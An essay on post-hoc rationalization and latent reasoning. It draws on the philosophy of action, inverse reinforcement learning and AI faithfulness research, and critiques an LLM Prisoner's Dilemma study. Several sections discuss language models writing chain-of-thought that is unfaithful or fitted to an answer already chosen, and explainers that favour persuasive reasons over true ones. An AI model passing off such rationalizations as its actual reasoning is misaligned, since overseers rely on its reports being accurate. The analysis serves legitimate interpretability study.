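# Post-hoc rationalization and latent reasoning: why an explanation that fits an action may not say why it was taken

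## Acting for a reason and supplying one afterwards

Post-hoc rationalization means starting from an action already taken and looking for a reason that fits it. The explainer is often the agent, as when a shopper tells a friend why she bought the more expensive coat, or a chatbot justifies an answer that a user has questioned. A reason found this way may be the one the agent acted on or only one the agent could have had, and an observer may be unable to tell which. Philosophers and psychologists studied this difference for decades before AI researchers took it up. AI systems now write long accounts of their own reasoning, and people want to know how far to rely on these accounts.

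Zhu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Recon*, illustrate the problem with a customer who orders orange juice at a café. "I was feeling thirsty" and "I like orange juice" both fit the order. Zhu and colleagues prefer the second explanation, since thirst would more naturally lead to water. That seems right if the question is why the customer chose juice over water, but thirst better explains why the customer bought a drink and not a pastry. Neither has to be the actual reason, since the customer may well like orange juice but have ordered it only because the person ahead in the queue did.

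Zhu and colleagues draw the distinction by asking what each kind of account starts from. Let *c* be the context, meaning whatever the agent had before it when it acted (the café, the menu, the queue), and let *a* be the action. Reasoning is the unobserved process that *c* sets going and that ends in *a*. If *r* stands for this latent reasoning and *M* for the agent's way of turning it into behaviour, then

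*M*(*c*, *r*(*c*)) → *a*

A rationalization starts from the context and the action together. An explainer *f* takes both and produces a candidate account, *r̂*:

*f*(*c*, *a*) → *r̂*

The action is an output in the top line and an input in the bottom one. While deciding, the customer could still have ordered coffee. The explainer starts from the order of orange juice, so any explanation they give, good or bad, has to lead to orange juice. The definition allows *r̂* to match *r* but doesn't require it.

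The same symbols apply to a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. Given a stretch of text, it computes how likely each possible next word or word fragment is, picks one, adds it to the text and runs again. On each run it computes long lists of internal numbers, called activations, and uses them to produce the next word. Nobody assigns meanings to the activations in advance, so researchers have to work out what they represent. A chain of thought is step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer. Because each new word depends on all the text so far, these steps can help the model reach its answer, much as jottings help a person do long division. Developers train some models, called reasoning models, to write a long chain of thought before answering.

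For a model, *c* is the question or earlier conversation, *a* is the answer, and *r* is whatever led from one to the other, whether in the activations, the written steps or both. AI researchers also use "latent reasoning" for a type of model built to carry out intermediate steps in its activations without writing them down. Here the phrase means the unobserved process behind any action, including a person's.

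### Three meanings of "post-hoc"

"Post-hoc" is Latin for "after this", and writers on explanation use it in at least three ways. An account may be post-hoc because it was written after the action, because its writer already knew what the action was, or because it played no part in causing the action. In the usual case, where a person defends yesterday's decision, all three are true, but an account can also be post-hoc in one sense and not another.

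Suppose a doctor prescribes a drug. A year later, a colleague reads the notes on the symptoms, with the prescription removed, and writes out how one might reason from them to a treatment. Although this text was written after the action, it is not a rationalization, because the colleague did not know which drug the doctor had prescribed.

Suppose a minister settles on a policy, then writes a supporting memo before announcing it. The memo predates the announcement, but it was written to fit a decision already made. A model's chain of thought can likewise come before the stated answer but after the model has determined that answer. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, call this "post-hoc reasoning". Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, deliberately produced it by adding the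 correct answer to each question and training a model to write out the full derivation anyway. The derivations in the training data were sound, but the model didn't need them to find the answer.

A text can also have no effect on a choice without being a rationalization of it. Someone lists the points for and against a job offer, loses the list, and decides by flipping a coin. The person wrote the list before knowing the outcome, so it is not a rationalization, but it did not produce the choice either.

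A writer who already knows the conclusion can also produce a text that affects it. The minister may find a hole in the memo and drop the policy. Cox and colleagues saw something similar in a task about spotting anachronisms, where the models they tested had little need of a chain of thought. When the researchers replaced the chain of thought with a misleading one, every model changed its answer more than half the time. They point out that whether a model forms an answer early is a separate question from whether later text can overturn it.

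This affects how to read the definitions in the AI literature. Liu and colleagues define post-hoc reasoning as reasoning that was entirely unnecessary for the model to reach its answer, and they describe the model as reaching the answer first and then tracing an argument back from it. The two descriptions often apply to the same cases, but a step can be unnecessary and still be used. Someone who could multiply 12 by 13 in their head may still do it on paper, and a slip of the pen will then give them the wrong answer.

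A rationalization can also be true. Suppose a friend asks the café customer about the juice a minute later, and the customer says "I like it", which was why they ordered it. The remark came after the order, was made with knowledge of it, and had no effect on it, so it is post-hoc in every sense. It is still correct, because the customer's liking for the juice did influence the order. The only question about an explanation given after the fact is whether it describes what produced the action. A chain of thought raises a further question, since the text itself may have helped produce the answer.

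### What "because" adds

If the customer's remark is true, the customer acted because of the liking, but philosophers have disagreed about what "because" means here. In the 1950s and early 1960s many of them, influenced by Wittgenstein, held that reasons could not be causes. On their view, to give someone's reason is to redescribe the action so that it makes sense, as when we say that the driver who raised an arm was signaling. *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a history of the dispute, credits the American philosopher Donald Davidson with demolishing that consensus. He did so in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), which he reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001).

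For Davidson, a reason fits an action only if the agent has some favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind (a want, a sense of duty, a passing whim) and believes that this action is of that kind. He calls the pair a primary reason. A man who exercises may want to lose weight and think that exercise will help him do it. Together, the want and the belief show what counted in favour of exercising from his point of view.

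They do not yet show why he exercised. A person can have a reason, and perform the action it favours, "and yet this reason not be the reason why he did it". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* entry gives an example. Larry goes to Gus the Barber. He wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. He also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes that Gus sells it. If he went for the haircut, then "Larry went, and he wanted cream soda and thought Gus had some" is true, but "Larry went because he wanted cream soda" is false. Both wants were real and both fit the trip, so we can't tell which one he acted on by listing more of his attitudes or checking more closely how well they match the trip. The difference must lie in how each want is connected with his going. Davidson proposes that the want for a haircut, with its matching belief, caused the trip, and the want for soda did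 not.

Davidson's argument is more a challenge to find an alternative account than a proof. Speaks (2004), in the lecture notes *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, says Davidson's main ground is the lack of any real alternative. The challenge is still strong because cases like Larry's are so common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a corrupt Chancellor who introduces a sugar tax to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The tax will also reduce child obesity, which is a good reason for it. If she cites obesity in Parliament, she gives a reason that justifies the tax but does not explain why she introduced it.

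Nor does the speaker have to be lying. Davidson describes someone who poisons Charles, wanting to save him pain and also wanting him out of the way, and who may be mistaken about which motive was at work. He adds that hindsight simplifies. What people later present as *the* reason was often, when they acted, one consideration among many. (Davidson's own terminology can confuse here. He calls every explanation that gives the agent's reason a "rationalization", with no suggestion that anyone made it up afterwards.)

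On the causal view, an explanation is wrong if the reason it names did not cause the action, however well that reason fits and however sincerely the agent offers it. For Davidson, an explanation can be correct without supporting precise predictions. A witness can be certain that a rock broke a window without knowing any law that determines which blows break which windows. Likewise, a true explanation of one choice may not reliably predict the person's next one.

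Davidson himself raised a well-known difficulty for the causal view in a later essay. A climber is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would do it. This want and belief so unnerve him that his hold loosens. Here a primary reason both fits and caused what happened, yet he did not let go intentionally. Saying "He let go because he wanted to be rid of the weight" gets the causes right but misleadingly suggests that he let go on purpose, which would matter to a court. Philosophers call such cases deviant causal chains.

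The obvious repair is to say that the reason must cause the action "in the right way", but it is hard to specify what that way is. According to the entry on action in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers require that forming an intention be the immediate cause of the movement. Others require that the movement be sensitive to circumstances. For example, a man letting go of a rope on purpose would open his hands differently if the rope were sticky, while the unnerved climber would not. Harry Frankfurt asked instead whether the agent is guiding the action as it happens. None of these proposals has won general agreement. Keil, in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, defends Davidson's opinion that the search for a specification is hopeless and even harmful. Speaks asks whether this leaves Davidson's "because" as unexplained as that of his opponents.

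Perhaps it does in part. But the climber shows only that causation is not enough, and we can still rule out the soda as Larry's reason for the trip because it had no influence on his going. An experimenter who shows that some factor influenced a choice has not yet shown that the agent chose *for* that reason, since a factor can also affect behaviour in other ways, such as by making someone nervous, as happened to the climber.

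### Accounts without causes

The most important rival to the causal view comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). Anscombe identifies intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies in a special sense. In her example, a man is moving his arms up and down. Asked why, he could answer that he is operating a pump, then that he is pumping water into a house, and then that the water is poisoned and he means to kill the people inside. Each answer gives a wider description of the same action, and together they show which steps are means to which ends. If he answers instead that he was not aware he was doing one of these things, he was not doing it intentionally under that description. He also knows what he is doing without observing himself, and for Anscombe this knowledge helps make the action what it is.

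If Anscombe is right, an agent who answers "Why?" while acting is not guessing at a hidden event. When his action fails to match what he sincerely takes himself to be doing, as when his hand slips and writes the wrong word, the mistake is in the action. An explanation would be wrong if it misstated the order of means and ends he was following. The agent has special authority about what he is doing while he does it, but it is much less clear that this authority extends to an explanation put together later or supplied by somebody else.

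Other non-causal philosophers have answered Davidson's challenge directly. They treat explanations by reasons as teleological, meaning that such explanations cite the agent's goal rather than a prior cause. To identify which goal the agent acted for, they ask what the agent would have done in different circumstances. For example, Mary eats asparagus that is both delicious and healthy. If she would have eaten it even if it were tasteless, but not if it were unhealthy, then she ate it for her health, and the explanation "because it was delicious" is wrong.

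A causal theorist can use the same test and take the answers as evidence of a cause, so experimenters do not have to wait for philosophers to settle whether reasons are causes. But if either reason alone would have been enough for Mary, removing only the flavour or only the health benefit changes nothing, and the test cannot show which reason she acted on. Davidson could insist that there is still a fact about which one it was.

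In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Daniel Dennett argued that attributing beliefs and desires to something is a strategy for predicting its behaviour, and that it has beliefs and desires to the extent that the strategy works. Philosophers call views of this family interpretivism. On such a view, if two sets of beliefs and desires predict everything the agent does and would do equally well, there may be no further fact about which set is the real one. In the café example, "likes orange juice" and "copied the person in front" predict different orders when the person in front orders something else, so the explanation that predicts tomorrow's order better is the better one.

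The main disagreement between Davidson and Dennett is clearest in the case of two agents who behave identically in every possible situation but have different inner workings. A causal theorist like Davidson can hold that the same stated reason is true of one agent and false of the other, whereas an interpretivist like Dennett would attribute the same reasons to both. For people, this is mostly a thought experiment. It has some practical importance for language models, because researchers can inspect a model's activations and may find that the account that best predicts its answers poorly describes how it computed them.

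### Faithfulness and plausibility

AI researchers usually discuss this using two terms, plausibility and faithfulness, whose standard definitions come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). An explanation is plausible to the degree that it convinces people, and faithful to the degree that it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output. The definition of faithfulness assumes that such a process exists, which puts it closer to Davidson's view than to Dennett's.

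An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, or the reverse. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a system that attaches a separate text generator to a model and trains the generator on explanations written by people. Its output will sound like a human explanation, but nothing ties it to how the model decided. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, and give the example of a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats plausibility as an incentive of the explainer, not a property of the explanation. This describes rationalization fairly well, since someone who has already acted and wants the listener to accept the action will look for whatever explanation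 persuades.

Asking people whether an explanation seems right therefore cannot measure faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that judges who understood the model well enough to tell whether an explanation was faithful would not need the explanation. Testing whether an explanation is useful does not measure faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words in the input whenever the model is correct and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with highlighted words, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked.

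Jacovi and Goldberg also set out the assumptions behind existing tests of faithfulness. One is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. This is false for a single decision, since two customers can order orange juice for different reasons. If the claim is about predictions over every possible input, Dennett might accept it, but Davidson would not. Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse the assumption; they point out that researchers were relying on it without saying so.

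They also recommend asking how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs, rather than treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation is an approximation, so on some inputs it will differ from the process it describes, and a critic who looks for a counterexample will find one.

A post-hoc chain of thought is not necessarily unfaithful. Researchers often assume that if a model gives the same answer with and without its chain of thought, the reasoning was post-hoc and probably unfaithful too. However, *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that answers stayed the same mostly on questions where the model already had a strong belief about the answer, while unfaithful reasoning was more common where its belief was weak.

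Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness has lasted better than any particular way of measuring it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, still uses the definition and describes faithfulness as an open validation problem. Researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they rely on proxies. Each proxy has its own assumptions, and the results can vary across tasks and models.

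## Why one action fits many lines of reasoning

The café customer's order of orange juice fits thirst, a liking for juice and many other reasons. Some of these reasons would make the order more likely than others would, and some were more likely than others before the customer ordered. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs given new evidence, combines these two probabilities.

An agent in the same context may reason differently on different days, and the same reasoning may end in different actions. Write *p*(*r* | *c*) for the probability that context *c* gives rise to reasoning *r*, and *p*(*a* | *c*, *r*) for the probability that the agent then takes action *a*. (The vertical bar means "given".) The probability that the agent both reasons this way and acts this way is the product:

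*p*(*r*, *a* | *c*) = *p*(*r* | *c*) × *p*(*a* | *c*, *r*)

An observer who has seen the action wants to know *p*(*r* | *c*, *a*), the probability of the reasoning given the context and the action. This is the product above divided by the total probability of the action, added up over every line of reasoning *r′* that could have led to it:

*p*(*r* | *c*, *a*) = *p*(*a* | *c*, *r*) *p*(*r* | *c*) / Σ *p*(*a* | *c*, *r′*) *p*(*r′* | *c*)

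The denominator is the same for every candidate reason, so *p*(*r* | *c*, *a*) is proportional to *p*(*a* | *c*, *r*) × *p*(*r* | *c*). Statisticians call *p*(*r* | *c*) the prior, *p*(*a* | *c*, *r*) the likelihood, and *p*(*r* | *c*, *a*) the posterior. An action rules out a reason only if nobody with that reason would have acted that way, which is rare.

### Two customers and a jug of water

Suppose that each customer at a café acts on exactly one of three reasons: thirst, liking juice or wanting vitamins. The numbers here are invented. A thirsty customer orders juice one time in ten, a customer who likes juice seven times in ten, and a customer who wants vitamins three times in ten. Anna and Ben both order juice. Anna usually goes to the café because she is thirsty, but the other two reasons are fairly common for her. Ben almost always goes because he is thirsty.

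| | Thirst | Liking juice | Wanting vitamins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of ordering juice for this reason | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Anna, before she orders | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Anna, after she orders juice | 23% | 54% | 23% |
| Ben, before he orders | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Ben, after he orders juice | 64% | 25% | 11% |
| Ben, after he orders juice again with free water on the table | 7% | 79% | 14% |

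For Anna, the three products are 0.06, 0.14 and 0.06, which add up to 0.26. The product for liking juice, 0.14, is 54% of that total, so liking juice is the most likely reason for her order as well as the one that best predicts it. For Ben, the products are 0.09, 0.035 and 0.015. Liking juice predicts his order just as well as it predicts Anna's, but thirst is still the more likely reason because he is thirsty much more often than he is there for the juice.

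This can easily mislead people because of a very natural way of thinking. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of what philosophers and psychologists know about explanation, Miller (2017) quotes the philosopher Charles Peirce on how people arrive at hypotheses. We observe a surprising fact, notice that it would be "a matter of course" if some hypothesis were true, and so have reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true. Choosing juice is close to a matter of course for someone who likes it. In Ben's case, that gives us reason to suspect that he likes juice, but it is not enough to make liking the most likely explanation.

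Now suppose Ben comes back, finds free water on the table, and orders juice again. A thirsty customer hardly ever pays for juice when water is free, so let the chance that he orders it be 0.02 if he is thirsty, 0.6 if he likes juice, and 0.25 if he wants the vitamins. His first order was seven times likelier if he liked juice than if he was thirsty, and his second is thirty times likelier. Together, the two orders lower the probability of thirst to 7%. The water helps much less in telling liking from vitamins, because it barely changes the ratio between those two chances. An observer would need a different change to tell them apart, such as giving Ben a vitamin pill at breakfast.

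Varying the context works here only if four assumptions hold. Ben must have the same reason on both visits. If he arrives with a fresh reason each time, the second order is no evidence about the first, and the probability that thirst explains the first order stays at 64%. Given his reason, the two orders must also be independent. If he orders juice on the second visit from habit, because he had it last time, the observer is counting the same evidence twice. The observer must also know what Ben would be likely to order for each reason when water is available. Finally, the true reason must be on the list. If Ben was copying the person ahead of him in the queue, the percentages will still add up to 100, but none of them will be for the true reason.

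### Sampling forwards and keeping the matches

Zhu and colleagues describe using rejection sampling to generate reasoning for a recorded action. A language model gets only the context, not the recorded action, and writes some reasoning before it acts. Researchers keep the reasoning if the model's action matches the recorded one and discard it if it doesn't.

A simulator that has Anna's habits exactly right generates 1,000 visits, and the sampler keeps only those where she orders juice. She is thirsty on 600 visits and orders juice on 60 of them. She comes for the juice on 200 and orders it on 140, and she comes for vitamins on 200 and orders juice on 60. Of the 260 visits kept, thirst accounts for 23%, liking for 54% and vitamins for 23%. These shares equal the posterior probabilities in the table because each attempt produces reasoning *r* and then matches the action with probability *p*(*r*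 | *c*) × *p*(*a* | *c*, *r*). The share of *r* among the kept visits is therefore *p*(*r* | *c*, *a*). The sampler also uses the action, but only at the end, to decide which visits to discard.

An explainer who looks at the order first and then picks a reason with the right posterior probabilities would therefore give the same distribution of answers. Knowing the action does not in itself make a rationalization unreliable. In practice, the two methods differ mostly in how much computation they need. Zhu and colleagues consider rejection sampling workable when a person chooses between two options but infeasible for free-form language, because a model could write for a very long time before it produced the remark that someone actually made.

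One problem is that the posterior may be spread over several reasons. An ideal explainer who names Anna's most likely reason will still be wrong 46% of the time, and being more careful won't help, because her order doesn't contain the missing information.

The explainer may also have the wrong priors. If a simulator treats Ben as though he were Anna, it will find that he ordered juice for the taste with probability 54%, when the right figure is 25%. More samples will only settle it more firmly on 54%. Rejection sampling draws from the posterior for the *sampler's* priors, and a language model that simulates Ben has whatever priors its training gave it. (Zhu and colleagues score a reason by how well a model can recover the action from it. That score tracks the likelihood and leaves out the prior, so it would favour liking for Ben as much as for Anna.)

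Finally, the explainer may be trying to persuade. Miller observes that when an explanation is meant to win trust, a less likely one may serve better if the listener finds it more convincing. Suppose that wanting vitamins sounds more sensible than the other reasons, and that Anna's explainer gives it four times the weight its probability warrants. The explainer will then cite vitamins for 55% of orders, although they were the reason for only 23%. Every one of these explanations fits the order, so a listener who hears only one cannot detect the bias.

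### Several reasons at once

The table assumes that Anna had only one reason, and the 54% is the probability that liking juice was that reason. Real customers can be thirsty, fond of juice and short of vitamins all at once, but the percentages don't measure how much each reason contributed to such a combination.

An observer who wants to allow for mixtures of reasons must add them to the list of explanations. Suppose Anna also feels like juice on half of her thirsty visits, and orders it on eight in ten of those. The combination then accounts for 51% of her juice orders, and thirst alone for 6%. Thirst now plays some part in 57% of the orders, up from 23% with the shorter list, although only the list has changed. Three reasons can combine in seven ways and ten reasons in 1,023, even without considering how much each reason counted.

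When someone acts for several reasons, "because she was thirsty" may be true and still leave out the reason that decided her choice. Whether the omission matters depends on the question, and "why?" is often shorthand for a longer question. According to Miller, most philosophers who write on the subject hold that people who ask why something happened want to know why it happened *rather than* something else. Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, Miller calls what happened the fact and the alternative the foil. If Elizabeth opened the door because she was hot, that explains why she didn't leave it closed, but not why she didn't turn on the air conditioning, since being hot was an equally good reason to do that. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* gives an example similar to the café case, in which Elmo drank water "because he was thirsty". That answers someone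 who expected him to drink nothing, but someone who expected him to drink tea needs to know that he hates tea.

A reason answers a contrastive question, such as why Ben bought juice rather than water, if it favours what happened (the fact) over the alternative (the foil). Liking juice answers this question better than thirst does, but that does not make it true. Perhaps Ben was thirsty, glanced at the menu and ordered the first drink he saw. Then thirst explains why he bought a drink, but no reason of his explains why he bought juice rather than water. An explainer who has to say why he chose juice anyway will cite a preference that Ben may not have.

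*Contrastive Explanation* (2018), which sets out a formal model based on Lipton's work, separates "Why P rather than Q?" from "Why P but Q?". In "Why juice rather than coffee?", the coffee is hypothetical. In "Why juice today but coffee yesterday?", both orders happened, and the observer can look for what differed between the two days. Putting water on Ben's table uses the same strategy of comparing real cases. Not everyone accepts that all explanation is contrastive. Miller reports that Van Bouwel and Weber think people sometimes ask about a plain fact out of curiosity, and then want the unbroken chain of causes that led to it. Someone auditing an AI system after an accident may well want that chain too.

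### From behaviour back to goals

A single order is thin evidence, but an observer might learn more from a complete record of behaviour. Computer scientists have studied how much such a record could reveal about agents that pursue goals. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to collect as much reward as possible over time. A reward function assigns a number to each situation, or "state", and in some versions to each action in it. The environment determines how actions lead from one state to the next. A policy specifies what the agent does in every state. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring the reward function, which here stands for what the agent wants, from the policy.

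In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterized all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. There are a great many, a difficulty they called degeneracy. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the exact condition. A policy π is optimal for a reward function *R* if and only if, for every action *a*,

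(*P*π − *P*a)(*I* − γ*P*π)⁻¹*R* ≥ 0

Here *P*a is the table of probabilities with which action *a* leads from each state to each other state, *P*π is the same table for the actions the policy chooses, *I* is the identity matrix, and γ is a number below 1 by which the agent discounts reward for each step of delay. The expression (*I* − γ*P*π)⁻¹*R* gives the long-run value of each state to an agent that follows the policy. So the condition requires that, from every state, the policy's action leads on average to states at least as valuable as any other action would. Setting *R* to zero everywhere always satisfies it, because any behaviour is optimal when there is no reward to gain.

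Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Amin and Singh show that multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same amount to each, leaves the best policy unchanged in every environment. The more serious ambiguity is between reward functions that differ in other ways, which can recommend the same policy in one environment and different policies in another. Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can choose how actions lead from state to state can remove this ambiguity with a small number of well-chosen environments. The proof assumes that the agent acts optimally and has the same reward function in all of them. Even then, the observer cannot rule out that the agent is indifferent to everything.

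People do not act optimally, but perhaps they choose better actions more often than worse ones. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider an agent whose choices are random to a known degree, with better actions more probable. Even an observer who knows every probability cannot determine the reward function. For any choice of long-run values for the states, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed policy. In an environment with ten states and four actions, a reward function consists of forty numbers. The policy gives only thirty independent constraints, since the four probabilities in each state must add up to one, so ten degrees of freedom remain.

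The observer cannot separate immediate reward from reward expected later. A customer might order juice for the taste now or for better health next week. But Cao and colleagues prove that the observer can recover the rewards, up to a constant, by watching an agent pursue the same goals under two different discount rates or in sufficiently different environments.

### When the agent may also be mistaken

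All these results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns goals into actions. The café calculation did too, since it assumed that a thirsty customer orders juice one time in ten. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe a person as a reward function *R* together with a "planner", which is any rule that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, bias and error. The observer knows the environment and the person's policy perfectly, and has to work out both the reward function and the planner.

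Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. A planner that ignores the rewards and always returns that policy is enough to prove it. Watching the person in more environments may not help, because the planner could ignore the rewards there too.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simpler accounts does not rule out such an absurd planner. They measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any correct account already contains the policy, because running the planner on the rewards produces the policy. Once the policy is available, an absurd account takes only a few more lines. One such account pairs the planner that ignores rewards with rewards of zero. In another, the person's only goal is to follow the policy exactly, and the person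 pursues that goal greedily.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that these absurd accounts are at most a small constant more complex than the simplest account that fits, in any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They also prove that reversing both the planner and the rewards leaves the complexity about the same. For example, an account in which the customer hates juice and reliably gets what he hates is about as simple as one in which he likes juice and reliably gets what he likes.

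They conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible account is much more complicated than the absurd ones. They argue that human biases are intricate, that people disagree with each other and with their earlier selves about what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple method for telling goals from mistakes. These arguments are weaker than the theorems. Human behaviour is itself very complicated, so even a very complicated sensible account may be the shortest way to generate it. Physicists also lack a complete theory, but few of them conclude from this that simplicity is a poor guide.

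A "small constant" difference in program length may also matter. A common way of preferring simplicity halves an account's probability for each extra bit, so a gap of ten bits makes the shorter account about a thousand times likelier. But when the gap is that small, which account is shorter could depend on the choice of programming language. Simplicity alone seems an unreliable way to decide whether somebody likes juice, though the theorems don't show that it must fail.

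Armstrong and Mindermann propose to solve this by adding "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They point out that people judge each other's aims and mistakes all the time and often agree. The theorem applies to human observers too, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from watching behaviour. For example, a waiter who remembers a regular's order assumes that people don't keep ordering food they hate.

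In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Nobody concludes that the student wanted to miss it. Drawing the right conclusion automatically requires more than assuming that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, because that would also be true of someone who reliably brings about what he hates. Shah and colleagues therefore also assume either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks.

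They tried both on simulated agents that moved around a grid and had built-in biases, such as short-sightedness and overconfidence. Learning an agent's way of planning could give better results than assuming the wrong bias. But the gain was much smaller than the accuracy they lost by using a neural network as the planner instead of an exact calculation. So assumptions of this kind avoid the impossibility result, but the inference is still difficult.

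These remedies work only if the rival accounts predict different behaviour in some context. If two accounts give every action the same probability in every context, observing behaviour cannot favour one over the other. Imagine two calculators, one that adds by carrying digits and one that looks up each sum in a stored table. If they cover the same numbers and take the same time, you can't tell them apart from their answers and have to look inside. Researchers have similarly examined a language model's activations to learn how it adds two numbers. Even an interpretivist like Dennett would have to grant that the two calculators work differently.

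### An argument from correlation

People who study language models often have many recorded actions, each with a written reason attached, and may look for patterns in them. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, did this with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that played repeated games of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both players choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get three points each if both cooperate and one each if both defect, while a lone defector gets five and the other player gets nothing. After every round the game ends with a fixed probability, which the models were given. On each turn, a model received the rules and the history of the match, and had to write its reasoning and then its move.

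The models produced nearly 32,000 of these rationales. Two other language models read a tenth of them and noted whether each mentioned how long the game might last and whether it modelled the opponent. Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that the rationales were integral to the decisions and not post-hoc. They point out that cooperation was less common when the rationale modelled the opponent, and that Google's Gemini modelled its opponent less often after the opponent had defected (70.2% of the time) than after it had cooperated (78.5%). They argue that there would be no reason for made-up justifications to vary so systematically.

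But it would. Consider an explainer who learns each move after the model has chosen it, and who can also see the history of the match. To justify a defection, the obvious thing to discuss is what the opponent is likely to do. To justify cooperation, it may be enough to say that cooperation pays. The study's own figures show how little this requires. In one set of Gemini's moves, from games with a 10% chance of ending after each round, the model cooperated on 83% of the 198 moves whose rationales modelled the opponent and on 94% of the 17 whose rationales did not. Turned around, the same numbers mean that the rationale modelled the opponent for 164 of 180 cooperative moves (91%) and for 34 of 35 defections (97%). An explainer who brought up the opponent at those two rates, move already in hand, would reproduce the pattern exactly. (With only 17 rationales in the smaller group, the difference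 might also be chance.)

The change after a defection is no harder to reproduce, because the explainer can also see the defection. "They defected, so I will" is a complete justification without any theory of the opponent.

The point holds for any such pattern. Write *t* for the text of the rationale. The probability of a particular text and move in a given context can be split up in two ways:

*p*(*t* | *c*) × *p*(*a* | *c*, *t*) = *p*(*a* | *c*) × *p*(*t* | *c*, *a*)

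The left side of the equation describes a reasoner, which writes its reasoning and then acts on it, while the right side describes a rationalizer, which settles on an action and then writes a rationale to fit. The two sides are always equal, so any correlations a reasoner produces among contexts, rationales and moves could also come from some rationalizer. These correlations are evidence against the possibility that the text was unrelated to both the game and the move, but they can't be used to distinguish reasoning from competent rationalization.

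Payne and Alloui-Cros also argue from how the models work. The model writes its rationale before its move, in one continuous piece of text, so in their view the rationale is how the model reaches its decision. This order shows that the rationale could have influenced the move, but not that the move was still undecided when the model began to write. In games with a 75% chance of ending after each round, Gemini cooperated only 2.2% of the time, so anyone who knew the rules of that tournament could have predicted nearly all its moves without reading the rationales.

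The study's most interesting evidence is an error in the only sampled rationale from those short games in which Gemini mentioned how long the game might last and then cooperated. Gemini put the expected length at four rounds instead of about 1.33, then argued that a game of several rounds rewards building trust. Payne and Alloui-Cros infer that the reasoning shaped the move, since without the error Gemini would probably have defected as usual. Their inference is reasonable, because four rounds is the right answer for a 25% chance of ending, so the error looks like an ordinary slip that would explain the unusual move. However, if Gemini was already committed to cooperating, it would have needed a longer game to justify that choice, and the wrong figure could have supplied that justification. Replaying the turn many times with the figure corrected would at least show whether the move depended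 on it.

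## Experiments that write reasons for recorded human actions

Online shops record what their customers click but not why. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?*, worked with 31,865 Amazon shopping sessions, in which 3,526 people carried out 230,965 searches, clicks and exits. They wanted to train language models to predict a shopper's next action, and suspected that a model would learn better if each action came with a reasoning trace, a text presented as the reasoning behind the action. No such texts existed, so they had another language model write them. They gave it the page the shopper was looking at, the action the shopper took, and examples from real customers who had thought aloud while shopping. If the shopper had clicked on a filter for products with four stars or more, the trace might be about wanting comfortable clothes with high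 ratings.

Finding out whether the writer of an explanation already knew the action usually takes investigation, but here the researchers put the action in the prompt, so every trace is a rationalization. Lu and colleagues say the traces are "not intended to replicate the actual human thought process" and are meant to improve prediction. Adding traces to the training records raised the share of actions predicted correctly from 9.3% to 15.8% for a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, but only from 16.7% to 17.3% for the larger Qwen2.5-7B. Lu and colleagues conclude that it is important to model why people act as well as what they do. But a trace can help a model connect a page with a click without being the shopper's reason, so the gain is not evidence that the model learned why anyone clicked.

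Researchers invent reasons partly because real ones are hard to collect. In *OPeRA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) recorded volunteers' Amazon shopping through a browser plug-in. After certain actions, the plug-in had an 8% chance of opening a box that asked the shopper to explain what they had just done. In four weeks, 51 people produced 28,904 recorded actions and 604 explanations, about one explanation for every 48 actions. Asking much more often would probably have changed how people shopped.

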